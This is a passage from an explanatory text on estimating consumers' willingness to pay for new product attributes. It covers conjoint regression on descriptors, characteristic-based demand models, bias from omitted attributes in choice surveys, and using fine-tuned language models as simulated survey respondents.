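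A mixture model would not determine how much she values the lighter laptop either. With a battery part-worth of 2.0, she has about a 15% chance of being a traveller. She probably values the lighter laptop at around 2.4 if she is one and around 0.4 if she isn't, so the estimate of 0.70, which averages the two, describes neither case well. If travellers wanted the same battery life as everyone else, her answers would not indicate whether she was one, and asking how often she travels would improve the estimate more than a better model of the population would.

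## Estimating a new attribute's value from attributes already measured

Hierarchical Bayes could estimate how much Maria values a lighter laptop because other buyers had answered questions about weight. Nobody has answered a question about fast charging, so an analyst has to estimate its value from answers about other attributes.

The usual justification is the economist Kelvin Lancaster's 1966 argument that people get utility from a good's attributes and not from the good itself (summarised in Koemle and Yu, 2020, *Choice experiments in non-market value analysis*). A commuter, for example, wants a quick, cheap and comfortable way to work, and doesn't care whether it is a train or a bus. Wierenga (1984), in *Empirical test of the Lancaster characteristics model*, points out that this view links economics directly to the multi-attribute models that behavioural researchers had developed to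 study consumers.

Conjoint analysis already relies on Lancaster's idea when it gives an hour of battery life the same value in every laptop. Estimating the value of fast charging from the value of a quicker start-up takes the idea further. It assumes that people like fast charging only because it saves time, and that a minute saved is worth the same in both cases. The second assumption may be wrong, because a minute beside an airport socket could be much more annoying than a minute waiting for a laptop to start at home.

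The idea also may not work if an attribute's value depends on the other options. Koemle and Yu describe regret models, in which people pick the option they expect to regret least, and an attribute causes regret only if a rejected option was better on it. Being very good on one attribute then doesn't fully make up for being poor on another, so an analyst can't simply add up part-worths. They cite a review of 21 studies, which found that regret models tended to fit better for important or difficult decisions, such as buying a car, and utility models for leisure and travel. The regret models also predicted somewhat better, but the differences were generally small.

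### Describing a new product in measured attributes

If the survey's attributes fully describe a new product, the analyst can add up their part-worths. Suppose a manufacturer plans a tablet with a clip-on keyboard. It weighs 0.9 kg, runs for 12 hours and costs $1,000. Its rival, a laptop at the same price, weighs 1.5 kg and runs for 10 hours. With the part-worths used so far, the tablet's lower weight adds 0.6 to utility and its longer battery life adds 0.2. Its advantage is therefore 0.8, or $200, and the logit formula gives it 69% of sales. McFadden's forecast for BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail system, treated the new trains in much the same way.

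This procedure gives a value of zero to everything the measured attributes leave out. Some buyers will dislike a keyboard that wobbles on their lap, and others will like detaching the screen to read in bed, but neither reaction affects the forecast. The procedure is therefore best suited to new combinations of familiar attributes, rather than entirely new ones such as fast charging.

### Predicting a part-worth from descriptors

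To value fast charging, the analyst can describe the attributes themselves. Suppose the survey measured buyers' WTP for 12 improvements that save time. For each one, the analyst estimates how many minutes it saves a typical buyer per week, then fits a straight line:

WTP = a + c × minutes saved + r

Here c is the value of saving one minute a week, and r is each attribute's residual, the part of its value that the line does not predict. In this invented example, the estimated intercept a is zero and the estimate of c is $2. The 12 improvements save between 5 and 40 minutes a week, with an average of 20 and a standard deviation of 11. The residuals have a standard deviation of $15.

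An extra hour of battery life saves 10 minutes a week spent beside a socket, so the line predicts that buyers would pay $20 for it. In the survey, they would pay $25. A fingerprint reader saves only 5 minutes, which predicts $10, but buyers would pay $28, perhaps because they also want the security. Faster storage saves 25 minutes, which predicts $50, but buyers would pay $35.

Fast charging saves 20 minutes a week, so its predicted value is $40. The uncertainty in that prediction comes from the residual that fast charging will have and from errors in the line:

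standard error = s × √[1 + 1/n + (m − m̄)² / S]

Here s is the residual standard deviation, n is the number of measured attributes, m is the number of minutes the new attribute saves, and m̄ is the average for the measured ones. S is the sum of the squared differences between each measured attribute's minutes and m̄. Fast charging saves the average number of minutes, so the last term is zero and the standard error is 15 × √(1 + 1/12) = $15.6. Estimating the line's slope and intercept leaves 10 degrees of freedom, so a 95% interval extends 2.23 standard errors each way. That gives $40 ± $35, or roughly $5 to $75.

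For a feature that saves 60 minutes, the prediction would be $120, with an interval of about $70 to $170. The interval is wider because 60 minutes is far from the average. It is still too narrow, because it depends on the line staying straight beyond 40 minutes, which cannot be confirmed from the measured attributes.

### Why more respondents barely help

The sample size in this regression is 12, however many people answered the survey. Suppose 500 people took part, and sampling error gives each measured WTP a standard error of $5. That error accounts for only a small part of the $15 residual standard deviation, since 15² = 5² + 14.1². Even with unlimited respondents, the residual standard deviation would be $14.1, because attributes differ in ways that minutes don't capture, and the interval would be about $7 to $73.

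Measuring more attributes improves the estimate further, at least at first. The table shows the interval for fast charging if the line and the residual standard deviation stay the same.

| Measured attributes | 95% interval for fast charging |
|---|---|
| 4 | −$32 to $112 |
| 6 | −$5 to $85 |
| 12 | $5 to $75 |
| 50 | $10 to $70 |

Even an unlimited number of attributes would narrow the interval only to about $11 to $69. Adding a second descriptor, such as whether a feature also improves security, could narrow it more. If that cut the residual standard deviation to $10, the interval would be roughly $16 to $64 with the original 12 attributes. But each descriptor uses up a degree of freedom. With 11 descriptors and an intercept, the equation fits all 12 values perfectly, even if the descriptors are random numbers.

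The interval also leaves out several kinds of error:

- **The minutes.** Nobody knows exactly how much time fast charging will save. If the estimate of 20 minutes has a standard error of 5, the interval widens to about −$1 to $81.
- **The price coefficient.** The analyst divided all 12 part-worths by the same value of a dollar. If that value should have been 0.005 instead of 0.004, all 12 WTPs are too high, and fast charging is worth $32. The residuals would give no sign of this, because the points would still lie around a straight line.
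- **The choice of attributes.** Designers shortlist the attributes they expect buyers to care about. A line fitted to those attributes may be too high for one that never made the shortlist.
- **The choice of descriptor.** Treating five hours of fast charge like five hours of battery life gave a value of $125. Counting the minutes saved gives $40, with an interval that doesn't come close to $125. The regression can't tell the analyst which description buyers have in mind.

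 Asking a few buyers what they would use fast charging for would help an analyst choose between descriptions.

The same regression can use one person's part-worths. If Maria's 12 values rise by $3 per weekly minute, her predicted WTP for fast charging is $60. Her residuals will probably be larger than the population's, because about a dozen choices measure her part-worths poorly. Hierarchical Bayes has also pulled those part-worths towards the average, so $3 probably understates how far her value of time differs from other people's.

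### Placing a new product among existing ones

Companies often have sales records instead of survey answers. To describe how the sales of 100 products respond to one another's prices, an analyst would need 10,000 numbers, as Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes (1995), in *Automobile Prices in Market Equilibrium*, point out. They avoided this by treating cars as bundles of characteristics, and estimated demand for essentially every model sold in the United States over twenty years. In simplified form, the utility of product j to buyer i is

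u_ij = β_i x_j − α p_j + ξ_j + ε_ij

Here x_j contains the measured characteristics, p_j is the price, and β_i is how much buyer i values each characteristic. ξ_j is the product's unmeasured quality, and ε_ij is the random term from the logit model. To forecast sales of a new car, the analyst enters its characteristics and price, calculates the probability that each of many simulated buyers would choose it, and averages these probabilities.

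The differences in β_i determine which products lose sales to the new one. If everyone had the same β, a new product would take sales from its rivals in proportion to their popularity. Berry and colleagues give the example of a cheap Yugo and an expensive Mercedes with equal market shares. A model without differences in taste predicts that raising the price of a BMW would send equal numbers of buyers to each.

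Suppose a 13-inch and a 16-inch laptop each have half the market, and a company launches a second 13-inch laptop identical to the first. If all buyers have the same tastes, each laptop gets a third of sales. If instead half of the buyers prefer small screens by 2.0 in utility and the other half prefer large ones by the same amount, the new laptop gets 29% of sales, about three-quarters of it from the existing 13-inch model.

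Sales can reveal these differences in taste when the range of products changes. Petrin (2002), in *Quantifying the Benefits of New Products*, imagines a market where three cars, two of them roomy, sell equally well, and another market without one of the roomy cars. If the remaining roomy car has two-thirds of sales in the second market, its buyers evidently care about space. If the two cars there sell equally well, there is no evidence that tastes for space differ.

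### The minivan

Petrin used a model of this kind to estimate how much Americans gained from the minivan. Ford had considered a similar vehicle in the early 1970s, but its managers worried about losing station wagon sales. Chrysler launched its minivan in 1984 and sold 170,000 in the first year. Over the next seven years, station wagon sales fell from 950,000 to 300,000, as Ford's managers had feared.

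Petrin's data covered 1981 to 1993 and included size, acceleration, fuel efficiency and drive type. To value the minivan, he also gave minivans their own taste term, which varied with family size, and used household survey data to make the model match the average family size of minivan buyers. The survey included only 120 minivan purchases, but that was enough for a reasonably precise average. Nobody could have estimated the taste term before 1984, because no minivans were on sale. Petrin's study shows how to measure the value of a new kind of product after launch, which is easier than predicting it beforehand.

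Even after launch, the results depended heavily on the model. Versions without the household data gave much larger estimates of consumers' gains, which Petrin traced mainly to the random term ε. Each buyer gets a separate random draw for every product, so adding a product raises buyers' estimated welfare even if it offers nothing new. For example, if a buyer is choosing between two equally attractive laptops, adding an exact copy of one raises her expected utility in the plain logit model by ln(3/2) = 0.41. At 0.004 units of utility per dollar, the copy's estimated value to her is $101.

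### What the unmeasured-quality term hides

For a product already on sale, the analyst sets ξ to the value that makes predicted sales match actual sales, so ξ includes the effects of styling, reliability, advertising and anything else missing from the data. A new product has no sales to match, so the analyst has to guess ξ. If a new laptop and its rival are otherwise equally attractive, a ξ of −0.5 gives the new one 38% of their combined sales, and a ξ of 0.5 gives it 62%.

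Analysts might use zero or the average for the company's other products. Neither includes the value of a feature that no existing product has, such as fast charging.

Surveys have a similar problem with alternative-specific constants. Koemle and Yu explain that researchers can also interpret the constant for "keep things as they are" as a preference for the current situation itself. They describe a Swiss study of water provision in which people chose the current situation less often when the survey described it in more detail. The description can therefore change the constant even if the attributes stay the same.

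### Descriptors from text and images

Some characteristics are hard to quantify. In *Demand Estimation with Text and Image Data*, Compiani, Morozov and Seiler (2025) recall the economist Jerry Hausman's objection that modelling champagne in this way would require someone to quantify the bubbles. They instead used neural networks to turn each product's picture or text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for similar content. They then compressed each embedding into a few numbers and used those in place of measured characteristics.

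The researchers tested this on 9,265 people who each chose one of ten books. They then removed that book and asked for a second choice from the other nine. They estimated the models from the first choices alone and used them to predict the second choices. A model using genre, publication year and length could reduce the prediction error by 11.7% compared with a plain logit model. Models using customer reviews reduced it by 23%, plot descriptions by 17%, cover images by 7% and titles by 4.3%.

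The table shows three of the books, with the percentage of people who moved to the most common second choice.

| First choice and most common second choice | Actual | Plain logit | Measured attributes | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dopamine Detox* → *Don't Believe Everything You Think* | 35% | 14% | 22% | 27% |
| *Please Tell Me* → *The Inmate* | 33% | 15% | 16% | 17% |
| *The Ashes & The Star-Cursed King* → *The Serpent & The Wings of Night* | 28% | 8% | 12% | 10% |

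Reviews did well on the self-help books in the first row. In the other two rows, every model greatly underestimated how many people would switch to the closest substitute, even though the two fantasy books in the last row belong to the same series.

All ten books in this test appeared in the first-choice data, and the model had a separate constant for each book's average appeal. A new book would have neither this constant nor customer reviews, so the 17% for descriptions is a better guide to what text could add before launch. Compiani and colleagues suggest using marketing images and early product listings for hypothetical products, but they didn't test this. They also applied their method to 40 product categories on Amazon and found that the most useful kind of data was hard to guess. Titles worked best for blouses, for example, and images for Xbox games. An analyst with a new product would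 have to choose which kind to use based on data from older products.

In a footnote about prices, Compiani and colleagues mention that researchers could regress the products' constants on price and the compressed embeddings. This is close to the regression for fast charging, and it could supply the missing constant for a new product. But the sample size would be the number of products, which is ten in the book experiment, even with 9,265 participants.

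Embeddings are also imperfect measures of the characteristics that matter. *From Unstructured Data to Demand Counterfactuals* (Christensen and Compiani, 2026) shows that treating them as the true characteristics biases predictions. When embeddings are poor, the model makes almost no use of them and behaves like a plain logit. The paper's correction adjusts predictions using the mismatch between the model and the observed choices, but it requires the original estimates to be reasonably close to the truth. In the book data, the model identified the closest substitute for four of the ten books without the correction and seven with it.

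The correction can't put a value on the hidden characteristic. Suppose e is how user-friendly a product is and β is how much a buyer values user-friendliness. Choices depend only on β × e, so doubling every e and halving β leaves the predictions unchanged. Christensen and Compiani therefore exclude questions about the effect of changing e. Their method can predict what happens if a user-friendly product becomes more expensive, but not what buyers would pay to make it more user-friendly. Compiani and colleagues similarly warn that embeddings may only be correlated with what buyers want, which makes them unsuitable for predicting the effects of a redesign.

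### Descriptors from similarity judgements

People can also supply descriptors by judging which products are alike. In *Triplet Embeddings for Demand Estimation*, Magnolfi, McClure and Sorensen (2022) showed students and online workers one breakfast cereal alongside eight others and asked which two were most similar to it. Each answer implies 12 comparisons, because both chosen cereals were judged more similar to the first than any of the six rejected ones. An algorithm used 107,820 comparisons to place 86 cereals in a six-dimensional space, with similar cereals close together.

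The judgements captured similarities that nutrition labels miss. They placed Cocoa Pebbles closer to Cocoa Krispies than to Tootie Fruities, although Tootie Fruities are closer in sugar, fibre and calories from fat. When Magnolfi and colleagues used distances based on these judgements to analyse supermarket sales, they estimated that a 1% rise in the price of one chocolate cereal increases sales of the other by 0.106%. Distances based on nutrition and target customers gave 0.069%. The higher figure is more plausible, but the judgements barely improved the model's fit. The model explained 83.8% of the variation in sales with the judgements, 83.7% with the measured characteristics and 83.4% with no distances.

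Magnolfi and colleagues didn't hold out any cereals, so their results don't show how well the method would place a new one. But a company could use the method before selling a product, by showing people a prototype and asking what it resembles. The same kind of question might work for attributes. Buyers could say whether fast charging seems more like a longer battery life or a quicker start-up, which would give the analyst some evidence for choosing between $125 and $40.

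### More flexible models of the same attributes

Neural networks can also replace the plain sum of part-worths. *ConjointNet* lets attributes interact in ways the analyst didn't specify. On the Moral Machine survey, in which people decided whom a self-driving car should spare, it predicted 78.9% of choices correctly, compared with 71.9% for a standard conjoint model. On a survey about cars, accuracy rose from 61.8% to 68.8%, but much of that gain may come from a better cut-off between predicting one answer and the other. A measure of how well the model ranks choices, which doesn't depend on the cut-off, hardly changed (0.659 to 0.661).

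Both tests trained the network on about 70% of the data and predicted the rest, with the same attributes in both parts. They show that the network can predict choices among new combinations of attributes it was trained on. *ConjointNet* suggests that such networks could help researchers consider implicit features like cuteness, but it doesn't test one. Flexibility alone wouldn't let a network estimate the value of fast charging. If the network had an input for fast charging that was zero for every laptop in the training data, training would never adjust the weights on that input. The network would still predict sales for a fast-charging laptop, but it would use those weights' random starting values.

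## How a missing attribute distorts the values already measured

The regression for fast charging used buyers' WTP for 12 other attributes as data. Those figures can depend on what the survey left out. If a survey doesn't mention how well each laptop is made, buyers may guess this from the features it does mention. The value they place on those features then includes part of the value of good construction.

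The cancellation argument for laptop weight depends on respondents treating weight as the same in every option. That is reasonable to expect if the survey states that every laptop weighs 1.5 kg. If the survey leaves out weight, respondents can imagine any weights. A guess that is the same for every laptop still cancels, but a guess that depends on battery life or price does not.

### Counting the same value twice

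Suppose an extra hour of battery life is worth $20 to buyers for its own sake. They also care about build quality, which they would rate out of ten, and a point is worth $50 to them. The survey doesn't mention build quality, but buyers believe that companies that fit bigger batteries also make sturdier laptops. For each extra hour, they expect build quality to be 0.1 points higher. The survey then measures

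measured value = own value + (believed link × value of the absent attribute)

= $20 + (0.1 × $50) = $25 an hour

Caputo, Scarpa and Nayga (2017) set out the algebra behind this in *Cue versus independent food attributes*. They call an attribute a cue when people use it as evidence about other attributes. The survey choices determine only the sum of the cue's own value and the value of what it signals, so $25 + $0 and $10 + $15 would fit the survey just as well as $20 + $5.

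Suppose the manufacturer plans a laptop that runs for 14 hours instead of a rival's 10 and has build quality one point higher. It will advertise an independent build rating, so buyers won't need to guess the build quality. An analyst who takes $25 an hour from the old survey and $50 a point from another study would value the improvements at 4 × $25 + $50 = $150. Buyers would actually value them at 4 × $20 + $50 = $130. The analyst's figure is too high because it counts $5 an hour of build quality twice. If the manufacturer charges $140 more than its rival, the analyst will expect slightly more than half of buyers to choose the new laptop, but slightly fewer than half will.

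The $25 figure is still right if neither company publishes a build rating, because buyers in the shop will then make the same guess as the survey respondents. The new laptop's longer battery life will be worth $100 to them, and its better construction will add nothing until they find out about it.

Guesses can also make a measured value too low. If buyers assume that each extra hour of battery life adds 20 grams, and they would pay $250 to save a kilogram, the measured value of an hour falls by $5. An analyst who later deducts money for the battery's weight will count the weight twice.

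Buyers can also take price as a sign of quality. If paying an extra dollar lowers buyers' utility by 0.005 but also suggests better construction worth 0.001, the survey measures a price coefficient of 0.004, which makes every WTP estimate 25% too high.

### How people react to missing information

*Modeling the Effects of Including/Excluding Attributes in Choice Experiments* (Islam, Louviere and Burke, 2007) reviews several other reactions to missing information that psychologists have found. In one study, people used their beliefs about price and quality to guess whichever of the two was missing. In others, people rated options with missing information lower, and some ignored the gap and gave more weight to the attributes they could see.

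Most of that research withheld information about only some options, so people could notice the gap by comparing the options. In a conjoint survey, an unasked attribute is usually missing from every option, and respondents may not think of it at all. If they do notice and value every laptop less by the same amount, the only effect may be that more people choose "none of these".

### Adding attributes to a steak

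Country of origin is a plausible cue, because people may take it as evidence of how food was produced and how good it will taste. *Effects of Additional Quality Attributes on Consumer Willingness-to-Pay for Food Labels* (Gao and Schroeder, 2007) tested this with steaks, surveying 310 people in Chicago and 767 staff and graduate students at Kansas State University. About half of the respondents chose among steaks that might carry a "Certified U.S. Product" label, first with one set of attributes and then with one more attribute added.

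In both places, willingness to pay for the U.S. label fell when the survey added a guarantee of leanness, but rose when it added the number of days before the sell-by date. We would expect the fall if people had been using the label to judge leanness. The formula doesn't explain the rise, since more information should leave people with less to guess.

Gao and Schroeder found that adding an attribute significantly changed willingness to pay (WTP) in 48 of 56 comparisons. That count probably overstates the evidence, because they ran t-tests on 1,000 simulated values of each WTP. The analyst chooses how many values to simulate, and with enough of them even a small difference can look significant. They also found that the attributes' order of importance never changed, so an analyst who only needs to know which attribute matters most may have less to worry about than one who needs dollar values.

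Caputo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 592 American steak buyers. They randomly assigned each buyer to one of three versions, each with eight choices followed by eight more with an added attribute. The table shows average WTP for two of the attributes in the first half and how it changed in the second. The attribute counts include price.

| Shown in first half | Added in second half | U.S. label, first half | Change | Guaranteed tender, first half | Change |
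|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 attributes | Leanness | $8.50 | −$1.06 | $4.23 | −$0.56 |
| 4 attributes | Sell-by date | $6.44 | −$1.04 | $2.89 | +$1.00 |
| 5 attributes | Omega-3 | $4.90 | about −$1.20 | $1.82 | +$0.06 |

The label's value fell by more than a dollar each time, even when the survey added the sell-by date, which had raised the label's value in the earlier study. The value of tenderness, which is a weaker cue to a steak's other qualities, fell once, rose once and barely changed once. This fits the idea that people were using the label as a cue. However, the extra attribute always came in the second half, so practice or boredom could have contributed to the changes. Caputo and colleagues allowed for people becoming more or less consistent during the survey, but nobody saw the same attributes in both halves, so it is unclear how much WTP would have changed without the extra attribute.

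Comparing the first halves avoids that problem, because they differ only in the attributes shown and in which people saw them. WTP for the label was 42% lower with five attributes than with three. WTP for tenderness was 57% lower, so the drop was not specific to the obvious cue. Caputo and colleagues suggest that people also treat tenderness as a sign of other qualities. Gao and Schroeder raise another possibility, that people have a rough budget for a better steak and divide it among whichever attributes the survey mentions. In that case, adding WTPs from several short surveys would overstate what people would pay for the whole product, even if none of the attributes was a cue for another.

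### Pizza and fruit juice

Louviere and Islam (2004), in *To Include or Exclude Attributes in Choice Experiments*, tested the effect of omissions on a larger scale. Their surveys on delivered pizza and fruit juice always included brand and price, but they varied whether each of seven other attributes appeared for each product. The pizza attributes included delivery time, crust and number of toppings, and the juice attributes included packaging and the percentage of real juice.

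Seven attributes can each be included or left out, which gives 128 combinations. Louviere and Islam used 32 of these for each product, choosing them so that the effect of each omission could be separated from the effects of the others. They assigned 18 people to each of the 64 surveys, 1,152 in total. Respondents saw one pizza or juice at a time and said whether they would buy it. Louviere and Islam then calculated every WTP in every condition and used regression to estimate how it varied with which attributes were present.

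In surveys about juice and pizza, including or omitting an attribute caused large, systematic shifts in the values measured for others. For example, whether the juice survey included packaging affected willingness to pay for many of the other juice attributes. The price coefficient for pizza depended on whether the survey included toppings and delivery time.

Louviere and Islam also point out that WTPs in individual conditions lay far from the average across conditions, but with 18 people per condition, much of that spread could be chance. In the laptop example, the average and standard deviation of buyers' battery part-worths both corresponded to $25 an hour. The average for 18 such buyers would often land anywhere from $13 to $37, even if every survey were identical. The regression is better evidence because, for each attribute, it compares the 288 people whose conditions included it with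 the 288 whose conditions did not.

#### Values and consistency

Leaving out an attribute can change how consistently people choose as well as what they value. If people choose 30% more consistently, all the logit coefficients grow by 30% in magnitude. The battery coefficient in the laptop example would go from 0.10 to 0.13, and the price coefficient from −0.004 to −0.0052. An analyst who compared only the battery coefficients might conclude that battery life had become more valuable, but an hour would still be worth $25. This is why Louviere and Islam compared WTPs. For the same reason, an analyst who combines results from two surveys should convert them into dollars first.

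Islam and colleagues used the same design with marketing students and estimated the two effects separately. For each attribute, their model has one term for how its absence changes the average utility of buying and another for how its absence changes consistency.

For pizza, none of the seven omissions had a significant effect on utility, but all seven made choices more consistent. Leaving out delivery time increased the size of the coefficients by an estimated 30% or so. For juice, six of the seven omissions seemed to make choices more consistent, though the evidence was weak for two. Some omissions also affected utility. People were more likely to buy when the survey left out pack size, sugar or packaging, and less likely when it left out the percentage of real juice.

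Islam and colleagues suggest that the direction of the effect depends on what people assume. Many juices on sale contain little real juice, so respondents may have assumed a low percentage when the survey didn't give one. In the pizza survey, delivery times ranged from 10 to 40 minutes. Respondents answered "yes" 59% of the time when the survey left out delivery time, compared with 55% when it was included. They may have been used to faster deliveries than the survey's average. In the model, however, consistency accounted for most of that difference, so the difference is only weak evidence about what they assumed.

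These results don't show that WTP for the remaining attributes was stable. The model gives each attribute level one part-worth for all 32 conditions and lets an omission change only how consistently people choose, so the value of a thick crust relative to a topping can't depend on whether the survey mentioned delivery time. Louviere and Islam had reported this kind of shift three years earlier, and the null result for pizza doesn't contradict them because the model couldn't have detected it.

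The two papers contradict each other on consistency. Louviere and Islam state that choices were most consistent when the survey included every attribute, although they don't present the detailed analysis. Islam and colleagues found that omitting attributes made choices more consistent. Both results are plausible, because adding an attribute replaces guesses that differ from person to person but also makes the questions harder. In the steak experiments, consistency rose when the survey added leanness or omega-3 and fell when it added the sell-by date. An analyst can't assume which effect will be larger in a new survey.

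### Removing attributes that people say they ignored

Hess (2014), in *Impact of unimportant attributes in stated choice surveys*, found much less distortion. He asked 916 rail travellers to choose among tickets that differed in fare, travel time, seat reservation, free wifi and flexibility. After eight choices, he asked whether they had ignored any of the last three attributes. About 24% said they had ignored none and 16% said all three. Each person then made six more choices without the attributes they said they had ignored.

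If the extra attributes had affected how people valued the rest, removing them should have changed the other WTPs. Among people who said they had considered wifi, WTP for it fell from £5.02 to £3.64. But it fell by a similar amount, from £4.97 to £3.72, among people who had ignored nothing and saw all five attributes both times. So the fall probably came more from repeating the exercise than from removing attributes. WTP for saving an hour of travel fell from £8.70 to £8.00, which could be chance. When Hess analysed people in groups based on what they had ignored, a few results changed but there was no overall trend.

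The formula predicts this for attributes that people hardly care about. The distortion is the believed link multiplied by the value of the absent attribute, so it is small when that value is small, even if the link is strong. The travellers still valued the attributes, but at only £1.00 to £1.36, roughly a fifth to a third of what other people would pay. They had also just made eight choices with the full list and may have carried those trade-offs into the second part. Hess notes that his study doesn't test what happens when a survey leaves out an important attribute, and warns that people may then guess its level.

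His results are still useful for designing surveys. Leaving out an attribute that matters is riskier than including one that doesn't, which seems to do little harm, at least when there are only five attributes and all of them are familiar.

### Modelling what respondents fill in

If analysts knew how people fill in missing levels, they could correct for it. In *Modeling behavioral regularities of consumer learning in conjoint analysis*, Bradlow, Hu and Ho clarify and extend their 2004 model for surveys that show incomplete products one after another. The model describes how respondents fill in levels missing from the questions, whereas HB's treatments of missing items fill gaps in the analyst's data.

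In the model, people may guess a missing weight from the weights of products they have already seen, but they also look for earlier products that resemble the current one. Suppose Maria has seen a 14-hour laptop that weighed 1 kg and a 10-hour laptop that weighed 1.5 kg. The next laptop runs for 14 hours, and the survey doesn't give its weight. If she averages the earlier weights, she will assume 1.25 kg. If she gives the laptop with the same battery life three times as much influence, she will assume (3 × 1 + 1.5) / 4 = 1.125 kg. If she values each kilogram saved at $250, the second guess makes the laptop worth about $31 more to her.

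An analyst who ignored the guess would attribute that $31 to something the question did show, probably battery life. Bradlow and colleagues applied the model and found that the relative importance of attributes could shift when people judged incomplete products, and that the order of the products mattered. Giving people different information about the product category beforehand also changed how they inferred the missing attributes.

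The believed link in the formula may come partly from the survey itself. Well-designed surveys combine attribute levels so that battery life and weight are unrelated over the whole set of products, but someone who has seen only two or three laptops can easily notice a chance pattern. Hung, Kurz and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect with prices. Respondents who didn't know shop prices inferred them from the prices in the conjoint questions. People choose "none of these" partly because they expect a better deal elsewhere, so the prices a researcher tests can affect how many people choose it.

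In *When Absence Begets Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, a reply to the 2004 model, Alba and Cooke (2004) welcome the attempt but doubt that people always fill gaps in the same way. Whether people infer anything, and what they infer, probably depends on how well they understand the task, whether a careful guess is worth the effort, and what they already believe about how attributes go together. Alba and Cooke add that the model's accuracy will depend on whether it can represent attributes over a realistic range of levels. If they are right, an analyst can't apply the $5 correction from one survey to another with different products or respondents. Bradlow and colleagues themselves call for more tests in real-world settings.

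### Stating the level or measuring again

An analyst designing a new survey can state the level of an attribute that won't vary, for example by telling respondents that every laptop has a build rating of seven out of ten. If respondents believe this, they have no reason to infer build quality from battery life, so the believed link is zero and the survey measures the value of an hour of battery life on its own, which is $20. The survey still doesn't estimate what build quality is worth.

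Some respondents may not believe the statement, especially if it implies that a $400 laptop is as sturdy as a $2,000 one. The statement also can't cover everything a cue suggests. The U.S. label remained the most valuable steak attribute even when the survey described leanness, tenderness and freshness. Gao and Schroeder suggest that a short list of attributes may not replace the label's overall signal of quality.

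If the old survey is finished, the analyst can run a smaller one that measures the old trade-offs again with the new attribute included. For the planned laptop, the new survey would vary price, battery life and build rating, and the manufacturer could use its values for all three. The part-worths for other attributes could still come from the old survey, converted into dollars, except for attributes that are also likely cues for build quality, such as brand. If the new survey shows that price was a cue, all the old dollar values need correcting.

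The analyst can measure the distortion by leaving the build rating out of a random half of the new questionnaires. The difference between the two groups' average WTP for an hour estimates the $5 distortion. If individual buyers' values have a standard deviation of $25, the analyst would need about 400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and more in practice because a dozen choices measure each person's value imprecisely. Asking the same people twice, as in the steak experiments, can require fewer respondents, but some of them should see the same attributes both times so that the analyst can measure any drift.

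Measuring again is particularly useful for an attribute like fast charging, which may change how much battery life is worth. Someone who can add five hours of charge in ten minutes has less need for a laptop that runs all day. An extra hour might be worth $25 in a slow-charging laptop and $15 in a fast-charging one, even if nobody guesses. A survey that describes every laptop as slow-charging would measure the $25 correctly, but the manufacturer needs the $15 figure. Estimating it requires a survey that includes both kinds of laptop and a model with a term that lets the value of battery life depend on charging speed.

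## Using language models to estimate the value of a new attribute

An analyst who can't survey people about fast charging can give the survey to a language model instead. The model answers the same conjoint questions many times, and the analyst estimates part-worths from its answers as if they were people's choices. This is cheap enough to try on dozens of ideas. It also produces a figure for an attribute unlike any that people were surveyed about, such as the certificate that the laptop was made without forced labour. It is hard to know whether that figure is close to what people would pay.

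### Why product text could help

A regression on descriptors uses only the similarities that the analyst thought to measure. People who write about laptops mention many other things that matter to them, such as how annoying it is to hunt for a socket at an airport. *Using LLMs for Market Research* (Brand, Israeli and Ngwe, 2025) starts from the hypothesis that a model trained to predict such text will answer a survey partly as the people who wrote the text would have.

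The reviews in a model's training text often leave out the price, and their writers are not a random sample of buyers. The model may also be repeating list prices. When Brand and colleagues asked a model for the most a customer would pay for a Surface Laptop 3, the median answer was $1,000, about the laptop's market price. They therefore concentrated on individual features, which product pages and reviews seldom value in dollars.

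A neural network trained only on conjoint data can't learn anything about fast charging if that attribute never varied in the data, but a language model has already learned from text that mentions fast charging. Training the language model further on a survey without fast charging can still make its answers about fast charging better or worse, because the same weights process every word.

### Putting a conjoint survey to a model

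Brand and colleagues mainly used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. In each prompt, they told the model that it was a customer picked at random by an interviewer while shopping. They then described two laptops and asked whether the customer had bought either and, if so, which one. They left the model's randomness setting at its default so that repeating a prompt could produce a different choice.

One of their laptop surveys had 216 possible laptops, or 23,220 pairs. They asked the language model about each pair 150 times, which gave about 3.5 million answers, compared with 3,600 from 300 people. They then used a logit model to estimate willingness to pay from the answers.

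Collecting so many answers from a model makes the sampling error tiny but doesn't correct the model's mistakes. GPT-3.5's answers implied that buyers would pay an extra $1,074 for a built-in projector, and a random 1% of those answers implied $1,075. People's answers implied roughly a third of that. A standard confidence interval around GPT-3.5's estimate would have been very narrow and far from the human value.

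The estimate also depends on how the analyst asks. In a pilot with an older GPT model, conjoint questions gave a value of $3.40 for fluoride in toothpaste, close to the $3.27 that Fong, Guo and Rao had found in a survey of real consumers. When Brand and colleagues asked the same model directly how much more it would pay for fluoride, the median answer was $1.00. GPT was also more likely to pick whichever product came first, so the researchers randomised the order. It almost never declined to buy when the question was "Which laptop, if any, did you purchase?", but declined more often when the prompt first asked whether the customer had bought a laptop.

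### Predicting three withheld features

To test the method, Brand and colleagues ran five human surveys in April 2024. About 300 American adults took each survey, answering 12 questions about two products at a time. One survey covered toothpaste in mint, cinnamon and strawberry, and another added cucumber and pancake flavours. One covered ordinary laptops, and another added the built-in projector. The fifth covered tablets.

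Brand and colleagues first put the questions to GPT-3.5 without further training. They then fine-tuned it, which means training it further on examples of the desired output. Each example paired a question from the ordinary toothpaste or laptop survey with a person's answer. The examples never mentioned cucumber, pancake or projectors, so all three were unasked attributes in the fine-tuning data. Finally, they asked the fine-tuned model about these new features and compared its answers with those of the people who had seen them.

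| New feature | WTP from people | GPT-3.5 before fine-tuning | GPT-3.5 after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cucumber toothpaste, compared with mint | Negative | Positive | Negative, within 30% of people's |
| Pancake toothpaste, compared with mint | −$7.00 | Positive | −$2.40 |
| Built-in laptop projector | About a third of GPT-3.5's first estimate | $1,074 | Close to people's |

The flavours' novelty seems to have influenced the original model's answers. Both the people and the model were told that some toothpastes had new flavours. In one of the model's answers, the customer refused two ordinary toothpastes because they wanted to try the new ones. After fine-tuning on answers from people who disliked even strawberry toothpaste, the model gave both new flavours a negative value.

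The projector result is more impressive because fine-tuning didn't just lower all of the model's estimates of willingness to pay. GPT-3.5's values for memory and storage were already lower than people's, at 64% to 90% of theirs. Fine-tuning therefore had to lower the projector's value relative to memory and storage, although no training example contained a projector.

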